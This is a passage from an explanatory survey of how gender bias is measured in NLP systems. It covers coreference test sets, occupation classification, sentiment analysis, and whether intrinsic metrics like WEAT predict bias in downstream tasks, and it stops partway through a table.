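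Researchers can also change one stage of a system's development at a time and rerun the test. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) did this with OLMo 3, whose developers have published its training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The researchers gave each copy a worker's occupation and education but no gender, had it write a story about the worker, and recorded the gender it chose. They collected 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations.

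The odds of a female character rose with every stage after pre-training. Compared with the pre-trained model, they were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on sample instructions and answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 times as high after training on problems with checkable solutions. If the pre-trained model had made half of its characters women, odds 3.14 times as high would mean about 76% women. The fine-tuning data contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, a difference Gadhia and colleagues consider too small to explain the shift.

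Internal tests can also be run on each copy of a model, so this advantage isn't unique to tasks. But only a downstream test can include the parts of a system outside the model, such as a cut-off or a separate classifier. The comparison can show at which stage a score changed even if the task is unrealistic, but showing how much the change would matter to users requires a realistic task.

### Swapping gender words or comparing real texts

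Most downstream tests follow one of two designs. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) classified 22 bias scores from papers that Blodgett and colleagues had collected. Six used a counterfactual swap, and the other 16 measured a group gap.

For a system that gives scores, the simplest summary of a counterfactual swap is:

average difference = average of (score of female version − score of male version)

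Suppose the hospital's software gives one application 7.0 with a female name and 6.6 with a male name, and gives another 6.6 with the female name and 7.0 with the male name. The average difference is zero, although changing the name changed each application's score. If the researcher ignores the signs of the differences, the average is 0.4. The signed average shows which gender benefits overall, and the unsigned average shows how much the name matters. But if the software's scores vary from run to run, the unsigned average will be above zero even if gender has no effect.

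All six swap scores in Czarnowska and colleagues' list use the probabilities a system assigns, while 13 of the 16 group scores use its final answers. Swap scores can therefore detect differences in probability that are too small to change any final answer.

Swapping the gendered words in a biography shows how a classifier's prediction depends on those words. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish this from what the classifier would predict if the person were of the other gender. A woman who had lived as a man might have had a different career and described it differently, and changing "she" to "he" doesn't capture those differences. Some swaps also produce nonsense, such as "he gave birth", an example from Sun and colleagues.

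Within those limits, a swap gives good evidence about cause, because only the gender words change. It can also show which mistakes those words cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at biographies that their simplest classifier labelled correctly only after the gender words were swapped. Before the swap, it had labelled 14.7% of the female rappers in this group as models and 7.1% of the male paralegals as attorneys.

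A group gap is usually measured on real texts about different women and men, so it includes the effects of every difference between those texts, not only pronouns and names. The other differences can be substantial. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to guess each person's gender from the biographies with first names, pronouns and titles removed. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, those classifiers were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

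Including so much makes the cause of a group gap uncertain. Female and male surgeons may specialise in different fields, for example, and some fields may be easier to recognise from a biography. The same problem affects GAP, a coreference test set described by Sun and colleagues that uses passages from Wikipedia. The passages about women are not the same as those about men, so one set may simply be harder.

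### Recall and precision can favour different genders

A group gap also depends on which errors the researcher counts. Suppose a classifier reads the biographies of 5,000 women and 5,000 men and picks out the surgeons:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons in the data | 200 | 800 |
| Surgeons it recognises | 120 | 600 |
| Other people it labels as surgeons | 10 | 150 |
| Recall | 60% | 75% |
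| Precision | 92% | 80% |

*Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of actual surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons, which is 120 out of 200 for women and 600 out of 800 for men. *Precision* is the share of its "surgeon" labels that are correct, which is 120 out of 130 for women and 600 out of 750 for men.

Each has a corresponding definition of fairness. If Y = 1 means that a person is a surgeon and Ŷ = 1 means that the classifier labels them as one, *equality of opportunity* requires equal recall:

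P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, man)

*Predictive parity* requires equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, woman) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, man)

The first definition comes from Hardt and colleagues, who had in mind cases where a positive answer is an advantage. In lending, for example, the definition requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Chouldechova (2017) gives the standard form of the second definition in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

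The classifier in the example violates both definitions, but in opposite directions. It misses 40% of the female surgeons and only 25% of the male ones, so recall is worse for women. Yet its "surgeon" labels are more often correct for women. A higher threshold for women would produce this pattern, because the classifier would label few women as surgeons, making few mistakes among those it labels but missing many real surgeons.

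If a recruiter invites everyone labelled a surgeon, some qualified women miss out on invitations because of the recall gap. Because of the precision gap, the recruiter also invites 150 men who aren't surgeons, but only 10 women who aren't. A team that reported precision alone could conclude that the classifier favours women, even though women make up 20% of the surgeons in the data and only 16.7% of those it recognises.

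A third quantity is the *false positive rate*, the share of people in other occupations whom the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons. Here it is 10 out of 4,800 women, or 0.2%, and 150 out of 4,200 men, or 3.6%. Equalized odds, the measure that Arzaghi and colleagues used, requires women and men to have the same recall and the same false positive rate.

The body of *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* uses "predictive parity" to mean equal precision, as most researchers do, but its appendix applies the term to a formula for equal false positive rates. These conditions differ because the false positive rate is calculated among people who aren't surgeons, while precision is calculated among people the model labels as surgeons.

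A classifier that makes mistakes usually can't satisfy all of these conditions at once. Chouldechova shows why with an equation that links the three rates to p, the share of surgeons in a group:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

In the example, 4% of the women and 16% of the men are surgeons. If the developers gave women the same recall and precision as men, 75% and 80%, the false positive rate would be 0.8% for women and still 3.6% for men. *Fairness Metrics (2020)* states the general result that groups with different p can have equal recall and equal precision, but their false positive rates must then differ unless the classifier produces no false positives.

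Chouldechova studied software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists had criticised its unequal error rates for Black and white defendants, and its maker had replied that its precision was equal for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. Researchers who study gender bias face the same choice between measures, which is easier if they have already stated which error harms whom. In hiring, a recall gap usually matters most to qualified applicants.

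### WinoBias and Winogender

Two test sets from 2018 apply the swap to coreference resolution. Both are modeled on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that is easy for people to interpret but hard for programs.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences covering 40 occupations, in a paper that is also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation, as in "The mechanic thanked the librarian because she had found the manual". The reader needs some knowledge of the world to understand that "she" is the librarian. According to the labour statistics that Zhao and colleagues used, 84% of librarians and 4% of mechanics were women, so this version fits the stereotype. The version with "he" contradicts the stereotype, although the pronoun still refers to the librarian.

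In the other half of the test set, grammar also helps identify whom the pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic called the librarian and thanked her", "her" can't refer to the mechanic, because the sentence would then need "herself".

Zhao and colleagues scored programs by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Their measure of bias is the difference in F1 between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. They tested one program of each main kind then in use:

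| Program | Meaning only: fits | Meaning only: contradicts | Grammar helps: fits | Grammar helps: contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 |
| Statistical | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
| Neural network | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |

The average gap was 21.1 points. Grammatical clues cut the neural network's gap from 26.6 points to 13.5, but the statistical program's gap was larger with them than without.

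Zhao and colleagues then changed the neural network's training text and word embeddings to find where its bias came from. The network had been trained on OntoNotes, a collection of texts in which over 80% of the people or things referred to as "he" or "she" were male. On the sentences that depend on meaning, replacing names in the training text with neutral labels reduced the gap from 26.6 to 21.3 points. Adding debiased word embeddings reduced it further, to 7.9. Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training text instead reduced it to 5.9, and making both additions reduced it to 1.1. Both the embeddings and the training text had therefore contributed to the bias. A WEAT score for the embeddings would not have measured the training text's contribution.

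The gap nearly disappeared on ordinary text. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders throughout a held-out part of OntoNotes, the neural network's F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, and the statistical program's from 61.3 to 60.3. Ordinary documents usually contain other clues to what a pronoun refers to, and Zhao and colleagues designed WinoBias to leave most of them out. The 21-point average therefore describes what these programs did with few other clues and doesn't measure how often they would make such mistakes in daily use.

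Sun and colleagues defend artificial test sets by arguing that if people can avoid mistakes due to gender bias, machines should be able to as well. This is a good reason to call the errors biased, but it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

Winogender, by Rudinger and colleagues, provides direct evidence that people can avoid these mistakes. The researchers wrote two sentence templates for each of 60 occupations. Each template mentions someone with that occupation, such as a paramedic, and a second person. The second person is either specific ("the passenger") or just "someone", and the pronoun is "she", "he" or "they", which makes 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences. Ten crowdworkers read each sentence, and the majority chose the intended answer for 718 of them. People don't always do so well, though. The paper opens with a riddle in which a boy's father has died and a surgeon says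 they can't operate on the boy because he is "my son". Most people reportedly fail to realise that the surgeon is his mother.

Changing "he" to "she" changed the answer in 68% of sentence pairs for a program with hand-written rules, 28% for a statistical program and 13% for a neural network. The programs also tended to link women to occupations with more women, and this tendency had correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 with American employment statistics.

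The neural network's 13% is the best score, but it should be read with some caution. A program that always chose the person with the occupation would never change its answer, so it would score perfectly on this measure while getting half of the sentences wrong. The neural network came fairly close to doing this, choosing the occupation for 87% of male and 80% of female pronouns. Even when the right answer fitted the stereotype, it was correct only about half the time. *WinoPron (2024)*, a revision of Winogender, therefore tries to separate bias from inability to do the task. It also treats forms such as "he" and "him" separately, which the original did not.

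Rudinger et al. and Zhao et al. both warn that their tests can demonstrate bias but can't prove its absence. WEAT and SEAT have the same limit. A downstream test, too, covers only the occupations and sentences its designers chose.

Both test sets are still in use, though often in a different way. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, gave six open models the sentences and recorded the probabilities of "he" and "she". They checked whether the models preferred the version that people considered more stereotyped. On WinoBias, the models' preferences matched people's judgments in 51% to 69% of cases. This is an intrinsic measure that uses a downstream test set, because the models didn't have to decide whom the pronoun referred to.

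Other researchers prompt models with WinoBias sentences, and the way they write the prompt can affect the result. In *No LLM is Free From Bias (2025)*, one model gave female answers to 35% of the sentences that depend on meaning when the prompt included two worked examples, and to 64% when it included four.

### Bias in Bios

Bias in Bios, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, is closer to a task employers might use, because recruiters look online for people in a given occupation. The researchers searched web pages collected between 2014 and 2018 for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They removed duplicates and kept the most common occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406).

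Because the job title supplied the correct answer, the researchers got a large set of real texts without labeling them by hand. But the people in the data differ from the workforce as a whole, since a surgeon with an online biography isn't a typical surgeon. Naming a person's current job is also easier and less consequential than judging whether to hire them.

Their main finding was that the classifiers had lower recall for women, relative to men, in occupations with a smaller share of women. The correlation between this recall gap and the share of women was 0.82 to 0.86 for their three classifiers, and still 0.71 to 0.74 after they removed names, pronouns and titles.

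This pattern can make an imbalance grow. If the people a classifier recognises become the next pool of candidates, each round multiplies the ratio of women to men by women's recall divided by men's. In the surgeon example, that factor is 60/75, or 0.8, so women's share would fall from 20% to 16.7% after one round, 13.8% after two and 11.3% after three. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds, letting the recall gap change along with the share of women, and found that the underrepresented gender's share kept shrinking. These results illustrate a risk of repeated use and were not observed in a real labour market, where new people also enter the profession.

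Researchers now often give a language model the biographies and ask for each person's occupation, without training the model on the task. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations (2025)* reports that recall was still higher when the gender suggested by a first name matched the occupation's gender stereotype.

Overall accuracy can hide such gaps, as in Sun and colleagues' example of secretaries and doctors. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution (2026)*, Llama 3.1 named the right occupation for 76.39% of women and 69.16% of men, which seems to favour women by about seven points. But the recall gaps within individual occupations had a root-mean-square average of 28.5 points. This average ignores which gender each gap favours and gives extra weight to large gaps. Some of the 28.5 points may be due to chance, because the researchers used a reduced version of the dataset.

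The choice of measure can also make a poor classifier look fair. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers (2026)* describes a test of 16 small open models on 30,000 of the biographies. Its gender gap is the total variation distance between the occupations predicted for women and for men, which is the share of one group's predictions that would have to change for the two distributions to match. SmolLM2-1.7B had a gap of 13.3%, compared with 28.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. But SmolLM2-1.7B predicted the right occupation for only 28.7% of people, while Qwen2.5-0.5B did so for 47.1%.

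A perfect classifier would also have a gap on this measure, because the women and men in the data really do have different occupations. Hardt and colleagues make this objection to *demographic parity*, the requirement that a system give each answer equally often to both groups. The requirement can penalise correct answers, and a system can meet it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. Equal recall avoids both problems, but measuring it requires known correct answers. Bias in Bios includes them, but most hiring data do not.

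## What has sentiment analysis shown about gender bias?

Sentiment analysis is the task of rating the tone of a text, usually on a scale from negative to positive. Companies use it on product reviews, complaints and social media posts. The hospital could run it on patients' comments about its nurses. If "She was a great help" scored higher than "He was a great help", male nurses would look worse than female nurses who had done the same work.

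Sentiment analysis suits researchers because the program's output is already a judgement of good or bad. They only need to swap the gendered words in a comment (a counterfactual swap) and compare the two scores. If the female version scores higher, the program favours women in that comment. Researchers don't need to know the right score, because both versions should get the same one. WEAT, by contrast, requires a list of attribute words, and WinoBias requires employment statistics to show which answer fits a stereotype.

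A sentiment score, though, measures the tone of a text, not the worth of the person it describes. A program may score sentences about men lower because it links men with violence, which is a different fault from rating men as worse nurses.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The best-known test of this kind is from Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They wrote eleven sentence templates. Seven have a gap for a person and a gap for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". The other four are neutral and have a gap only for the person, as in "I saw my mom in the market". The person can be any of 20 phrases (such as "my sister" or "my brother") or 40 first names, half of them female, and each of the seven emotion templates takes 20 emotion words. Filling the gaps in every possible way gives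 7 × 20 × 60 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences, called the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad slipped these sentences into a public competition. Fifty teams had built systems that read a tweet and rate, from 0 to 1, how much anger, fear, joy or sadness it expresses or how positive it is. The teams knew that there was a second test set but learned its purpose only afterwards. For each of the 219 systems submitted, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores. This is how many systems gave significantly higher scores to one gender:

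| Quality rated | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Positive tone | 22 | 9 | 5 |

About three quarters of the systems leaned toward one gender. Kiritchenko and Mohammad connect the pattern with two common stereotypes, that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. But the pattern fits other stereotypes badly. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1976 experiment in which people who watched an infant's reaction tended to call it anger if they thought the infant was a boy and fear if they thought it was a girl. More of the 2018 systems leaned the opposite way, linking anger more with women and fear more with men.

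The differences were small. Among systems that scored one gender significantly higher, the average difference was at most 0.03, although a single pair of sentences could differ by as much as 0.34. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, calculate that an average difference of 3% of the scale equals 0.12 stars on a scale of one to five stars. That could mean 12 out of 100 reviews lose one star each, or three out of 100 drop from five stars to one.

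Gender words tended to matter slightly more in the neutral sentences. Similarly, programs tested on WinoBias relied on gender most when a sentence offered few other clues. Far fewer sentiment systems showed a statistically significant gender bias on the neutral sentences alone, but that test was much weaker because it compared only 44 pairs.

A system could show no significant lean even if its scores changed with gender, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. On the four emotion tasks, when these systems' scores changed, they moved by an average of 0.040 to 0.049 in one direction or the other, which was more than the scores of the systems that did lean. Most of the systems with no significant lean had also done poorly on the tweets, so a system that performed badly could appear fair.

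### Film reviews in a male and a female version

Jentzsch and Turan (2022), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, dealt with this cancelling by reporting two figures for each classifier, and they used real texts instead of templates. They took 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, half for training and half for testing. Reviews with up to four stars out of ten counted as negative, and those with seven or more as positive. They fine-tuned seven public BERT-type models on the training half to score reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They then wrote every test review in two versions, one with all the gender words male and one with them all female.

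They used three lists of gender words. The shortest has five pairs, all pronouns. The middle one has 17 pairs and adds words such as "mother" and "father". The longest has 341 pairs, including "policeman" and "waitress". For each list, they trained a model on the original reviews, on reviews without the listed words, and on a balanced set that contained a male and a female version of every review. Three lists and three kinds of training data make nine conditions, and seven models in nine conditions make the paper's 63 classifiers. (Strictly, these are 63 measurements of 49 trained models, because a model trained on the original reviews serves for all three lists.)

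The bias in a single review i is the difference between the scores of its two versions:

bias(i) = score of male version − score of female version

Jentzsch and Turan average this over N reviews in two ways:

total bias = sum of bias(i) / N

absolute bias = sum of |bias(i)| / N

Total bias is the average signed difference produced by a counterfactual swap, and absolute bias is the average size of that difference, ignoring sign. If one review has a bias of +0.02 and another −0.02, the total bias is 0 and the absolute bias is 0.02.

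Absolute and total bias can differ widely or match, as two classifiers in the study show. Both started from versions of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and were trained on the original reviews. With the 17-pair list, ALBERT-base had an absolute bias of 0.0093 but a total bias of only 0.0002, so its shifts towards the male and female versions nearly cancelled out. With the pronoun list, ALBERT-large had 0.0086 on both measures, so almost all of its shifts favoured the male versions.

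Counting the reviews that favour each gender can give yet another answer. With the longest list, ALBERT-base scored the male version higher in 11,645 reviews and the female version higher in 9,112. These counts correct for two column headings that appear to be swapped in the paper's appendix. But the classifier's total bias was −0.0023, in favour of women, because the shifts towards women were larger. Four other classifiers that the paper counts as favouring women also scored the male version higher in more reviews.

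Of the 63 classifiers, 57 had a highly significant bias, with 41 favouring the male versions and 16 the female ones. Absolute bias ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0172. These averages exclude reviews whose score didn't change, such as those without any of the listed words. Over all 25,000 test reviews, the range was 0.0010 to 0.0143.

### What a shift of one or two hundredths can change

Statistical significance indicates little about the size of the bias here. Most of the tests had 16,000 or more changed scores, so even a tiny bias is very unlikely to be due to chance. ALBERT-base's total bias of 0.0002 counted as highly significant. Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge that the number of reviews probably contributed to the significance of the results.

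If a program turns scores into labels, a small shift matters only near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a review that falls from 0.90 to 0.88 is still positive, while one that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 becomes negative. Even at the largest average shift in Jentzsch and Turan's study, 0.0172, a typical review's label would change only if its score was within about 0.02 of the threshold. They report scores but not how many labels changed.

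Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured both on a different task, giving the language model Qwen3-32B texts from Bias in Bios and asking whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Making the person in the text female lowered the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse", by about 0.5. If the model were undecided about a biography, this would cut the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the model was usually confident, with log-odds at least 15 from zero, where a change of 0.5 makes no practical difference. The gender swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless rewording did.

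Small shifts matter more when a program averages scores or ranks by them. Jentzsch and Turan worry that a website might recommend a film less often because of the gender of its characters. If the website averaged the scores of a thousand reviews per film, shifts in opposite directions would largely cancel out, but a consistent shift would remain, however many reviews there were. ALBERT-large, with a total bias of 0.0137 on the longest list, could push a film below a close competitor. ALBERT-base on the 17-pair list could hardly do so, although its scores for single reviews shifted nearly as much as those of some classifiers that clearly favored one gender.

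### Does gender move the score, or does any change of wording?

Absolute bias can't be negative, so anything that makes a classifier's scores unstable will raise it. If a classifier's score changes when "film" becomes "movie", it will probably also change when "he" becomes "she". To distinguish gender bias from this general instability, a researcher has to swap words unrelated to gender as well and compare the results. Jentzsch and Turan report no such comparison.

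Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a large model from 2025, 919 medical exam questions about patients. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase comparison, the first figure would have looked like serious gender bias. The test is strict because paraphrases can slightly alter the meaning, so the result doesn't prove that gender had no effect.

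Two findings in the film study fit this explanation. First, less accurate classifiers tended to have higher absolute bias (a correlation of −0.48), whereas total bias had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Second, absolute bias rose with the length of the word list in almost every condition. Jentzsch and Turan take this as a sign that most gender words carry some bias, but a longer list also changes more of each review. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, on paraphrased medical cases. On two of three questions, the share of changed answers rose from 5% or 6% when the paraphrase altered a twentieth of the text to 13% or 14% when it altered more than half.

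The longest list probably also makes some reviews read strangely. It includes "giant", "count" and "god", which occurs 5,324 times in the reviews. Jentzsch and Turan say that some words have no good counterpart, so they had to pair "guy" with "gal" and "feminism" with "masculism". A classifier may react to a word's oddness rather than its gender.

Random instability is a poor explanation for score shifts that mostly favour one gender, because random shifts would favour each gender about half the time. When only pronouns were swapped, ALBERT-large scored the male version higher in 14,075 reviews and the female version higher in 2,120. Something about the pronouns caused this difference. It may have been gender, or possibly word frequency, since "he" occurs 46,634 times in the reviews and "she" 26,377 times. Replacing common neutral words with rarer synonyms would help to decide between these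 explanations.

### Did the bias come from the pre-trained models?

Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias more likely came from the public pre-trained models than from the film reviews, because deleting or balancing the gender words in the training reviews made little difference. But deleting words tests only what a classifier learns from those words. Suppose reviewers dislike romantic comedies, so the classifier learns to associate weddings with bad reviews. If the pre-trained model already associates weddings more with "she" than with "he", then "she" can lower a score even if it was deleted from every training review. This bias would come from the model and the reviews together.

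Balancing the gender words did make a difference to total bias. These are averages over the seven models and three lists, calculated from the paper's figures:

| Training reviews | Absolute bias | Size of total bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0059 | 0.0031 |
| Gender words deleted | 0.0050 | 0.0022 |
| Genders balanced | 0.0049 | 0.0011 |

Much of the fall in total bias is due to ALBERT-large, but without that model, balancing still lowers the average from 0.0017 to 0.0011. All six classifiers that did not reach high significance were also trained on balanced reviews. So balancing seems to have made the shifts more even between the genders without making them much smaller, and a researcher who looks mainly at absolute bias will miss the change. However, the balanced set was twice as large as the original, which may also have contributed.

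Other evidence on the origin of the bias is mixed. In the 2018 competition, for example, a simple baseline that learned only from the words in labelled tweets, without any pre-trained model, also showed a small gender bias.

### Are larger models more biased?

Jentzsch and Turan also report that bias grew with the size of the model. The last column below averages the absolute bias in their nine conditions:

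| Model | Parameters (millions) | Layers | Accuracy on original reviews | Average absolute bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 | 6 | 81.2% | 0.0034 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 12 | 81.8% | 0.0040 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 24 | 80.5% | 0.0063 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 12 | 81.8% | 0.0028 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 24 | 82.0% | 0.0034 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 12 | 69.3% | 0.0074 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 24 | 78.4% | 0.0095 |

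The larger model has the higher average within each family, but the claim fails across families. The two ALBERT models have by far the fewest parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the most bias, while RoBERTa-large has the most parameters and no more bias than DistilBERT. ALBERT has few parameters because it reuses the same ones in every layer, so the number of layers might still matter. But ALBERT-base has as many layers as BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, and roughly two to three times their bias. It is also the least accurate model in the table, which again suggests unsteadiness.

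The pattern isn't consistent even within model families. ALBERT-large had more absolute bias than ALBERT-base in only six of the nine conditions, and the two RoBERTa models were almost equal on pronouns. Differences of this size could come from randomness in training. A fine-tuned classifier starts with some random numbers, and Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez found that bias varied substantially between runs that differed only in those numbers, even though accuracy stayed the same. They therefore trained each classifier five times and used the majority vote. Jentzsch and Turan don't report such repeats, but they did retrain models in 21 conditions with different batch sizes (the number of reviews the model processes at once) and saw no sign that bias depended on batch size, which is somewhat reassuring.

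### The sentiment of names in embeddings

An intrinsic measure of the same preference gives a weaker result. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, measured how close GloVe embeddings of male and female first names lay to long lists of positive and negative emotion words. With the names Caliskan and colleagues used, the male names were slightly more positive. With a much larger set from a baby-name website, they found "no clear difference" between the genders.

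The paper is inconsistent about this. A later passage says that male names were slightly more positive in the larger set too, and the conclusion repeats the finding without mentioning the exception. At most, then, the embeddings were slightly biased towards men.

This doesn't contradict the film study, where the lean was also slight and most classifiers favoured men. The studies used different models, and one looked at names while the other looked mainly at pronouns and nouns. A longer word list also has a different effect in each study. It lets Sutton and colleagues average over more names, which reduces the influence of any one name's peculiarities, but it means that Jentzsch and Turan change more words in the same review, so the score has more chances to change.

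### Other languages

*Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) adapted the Equity Evaluation Corpus to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German with the help of native speakers. Swapping gender is harder in some of these languages because changing "he" to "she" can require changing other words in the sentence. The researchers then trained classifiers on Amazon reviews to predict ratings of one to five stars.

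The classifiers often favoured women. The researchers suggest that this is because a link between men and aggression can count against men in sentiment analysis, whereas a link between men and prestigious jobs usually favours them in tasks such as naming occupations. The direction of gender bias in one task therefore doesn't predict its direction in another. Pre-trained models were also less biased than simple classifiers without pre-training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training is the main source of bias.

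Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez used the same sentences to study a common shortcut. A developer who has no labelled reviews in Japanese can take a model pre-trained on many languages, fine-tune it on English reviews and then use it on Japanese ones. The researchers compared this with a model pre-trained and fine-tuned only in the target language. They expected the effect on gender bias to depend on grammar. Spanish and German mark gender on many words, so a model trained on one of them alone learns a lot about gender, and adding other languages should dilute that information. In Japanese, Chinese and English, adding other languages should increase it. As predicted, multilingual pre-training lowered gender bias in Spanish and German and raised it in the other three. The Japanese-only classifier had almost no gender bias, while the multilingual one clearly favoured women when used on Japanese.

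Their study also shows that neither total nor absolute bias distinguishes many small changes in score from a few large ones. The two Chinese classifiers had average biases of similar size, in opposite directions. The one trained only on Chinese mostly changed a review's score by one star, whereas the one fine-tuned on English often jumped between one star and five. In a hundred reviews, twelve one-star changes and three four-star changes both give an average absolute bias of 0.12. The researchers therefore also tabulate how often each score for a male sentence occurs with each score for its female counterpart.

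### Large language models since 2025

A general-purpose model can rate sentiment from an instruction alone, without fine-tuning. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, four small open models rated the emotion in each sentence of the Equity Evaluation Corpus this way, from 1 to 100. All four rated sentences about women marginally higher. In 2018, too, systems that gave women higher scores for anger, joy and sadness outnumbered those that gave men higher scores. The four models' ranking by gender bias depended on the test. Llama was the least biased on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs but third on the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

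Herbert and colleagues used longer and more varied texts. They took 1,000 captions describing a person in a photograph, swapped the person's gender, and asked six models to choose the person's likely emotions from a list of 26. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant difference between genders for any emotion. GPT-4o mini showed a significant difference only for confusion, Mistral only for pleasure, and Llama 3.3 only for anticipation and sensitivity.

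The paper concludes that most of the models have significant gender biases, but its figures don't support that. Only four of its 155 tests were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance if gender had no effect. Even a model unaffected by gender would have about a 74% chance of at least one significant result across its 26 tests, assuming the tests are independent (1 − 0.95²⁶ = 0.74).

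The study also doesn't show that the models ignored gender, because it only compares how often a model named each emotion for women and for men across all the captions. If the swap added "fear" to 50 captions and removed it from 50 others, the totals would be equal. Like total bias, this measure misses changes that cancel out, and the paper has no equivalent of absolute bias to detect them.

Two studies from 2026 extend the method to other judgements. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* describes a test in which nine large models judged whether the behaviour in a sentence was fair. The test used 550 sentences, each in 27 versions with different pronouns and genders, including non-binary ones, which the Equity Evaluation Corpus and the film study leave out. At one extreme, the most accurate model was 19.6% more likely to judge sentences about a single non-binary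 person "fair".

*Unequal Verdicts* (2026) had six models judge whether statements were true, changing only the gender in the speaker's job title. It separates "instability bias", where verdicts change in no clear direction, from "directional bias", much as Jentzsch and Turan separated absolute from total bias. Between 5.8% and 23.6% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the pair of versions compared. Llama-3.2 3B, the paper's example of instability, had the highest rate. Five of the six models had a statistically significant directional bias.

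## Do internal scores predict bias in tasks?

Suppose the hospital could build its ranking software on any of ten language models. Running WEAT on all ten would take little work, but a downstream test would mean building the software ten times. If the models with low WEAT scores also produced the fairest rankings, the hospital could skip most of that building. Researchers who debias embeddings depend on the same link, because they often show only that an internal score has fallen. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, SEAT, but found no study that had checked whether a lower score means less bias in an application.

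Researchers check whether internal scores predict bias in tasks by measuring both in many systems and computing the correlation. With each system plotted as a point, the correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no straight-line trend. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line through the points accounts for, so a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36%.

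### Embeddings made more and less biased on purpose

The researchers, most of them at the University of Edinburgh, needed many sets of embeddings that differed in bias. They trained them with two common methods, word2vec and fastText. The main difference is that fastText also learns embeddings for fragments of words, so "childish" gets part of its embedding from "child" and "ish". They trained the embeddings on Wikipedia for coreference resolution and on tweets for hate speech detection.

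They then raised or lowered the bias in two ways. The first was to delete up to 5% of the training text. Deleting some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens a stereotype, and deleting some like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. The second was an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which moves some pairs of words in finished embeddings closer together and others further apart. To reduce bias, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", and to increase bias it does the opposite. Both methods change which words are neighbours, so they avoid the weakness that Gonen and Goldberg found in debiasing that removes only a gender direction.

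For each set of English embeddings, the team computed three WEAT effect sizes: one for career and family, one for mathematics and the arts, and one for science and the arts. They then trained a program on the embeddings, which they kept fixed, and measured gaps in its precision and recall. For coreference, they compared WinoBias sentences that fit a stereotype with sentences that contradict it. For English hate speech detection, they compared tweets aimed at men with tweets aimed at women.

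For Spanish, the team left out coreference, because the language marks gender on so many words that the grammar would reveal the answers. They also had to write new WEAT lists, because nearly all the abstract nouns for both science and art in the existing translation were grammatically feminine ("ciencia", "geometría", "escultura", "novela"). They replaced many of these nouns with words that have a male and a female form, such as "científico" and "científica".

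These are the results for gender, with all the modified embeddings for a task pooled:

| Task | word2vec | fastText |
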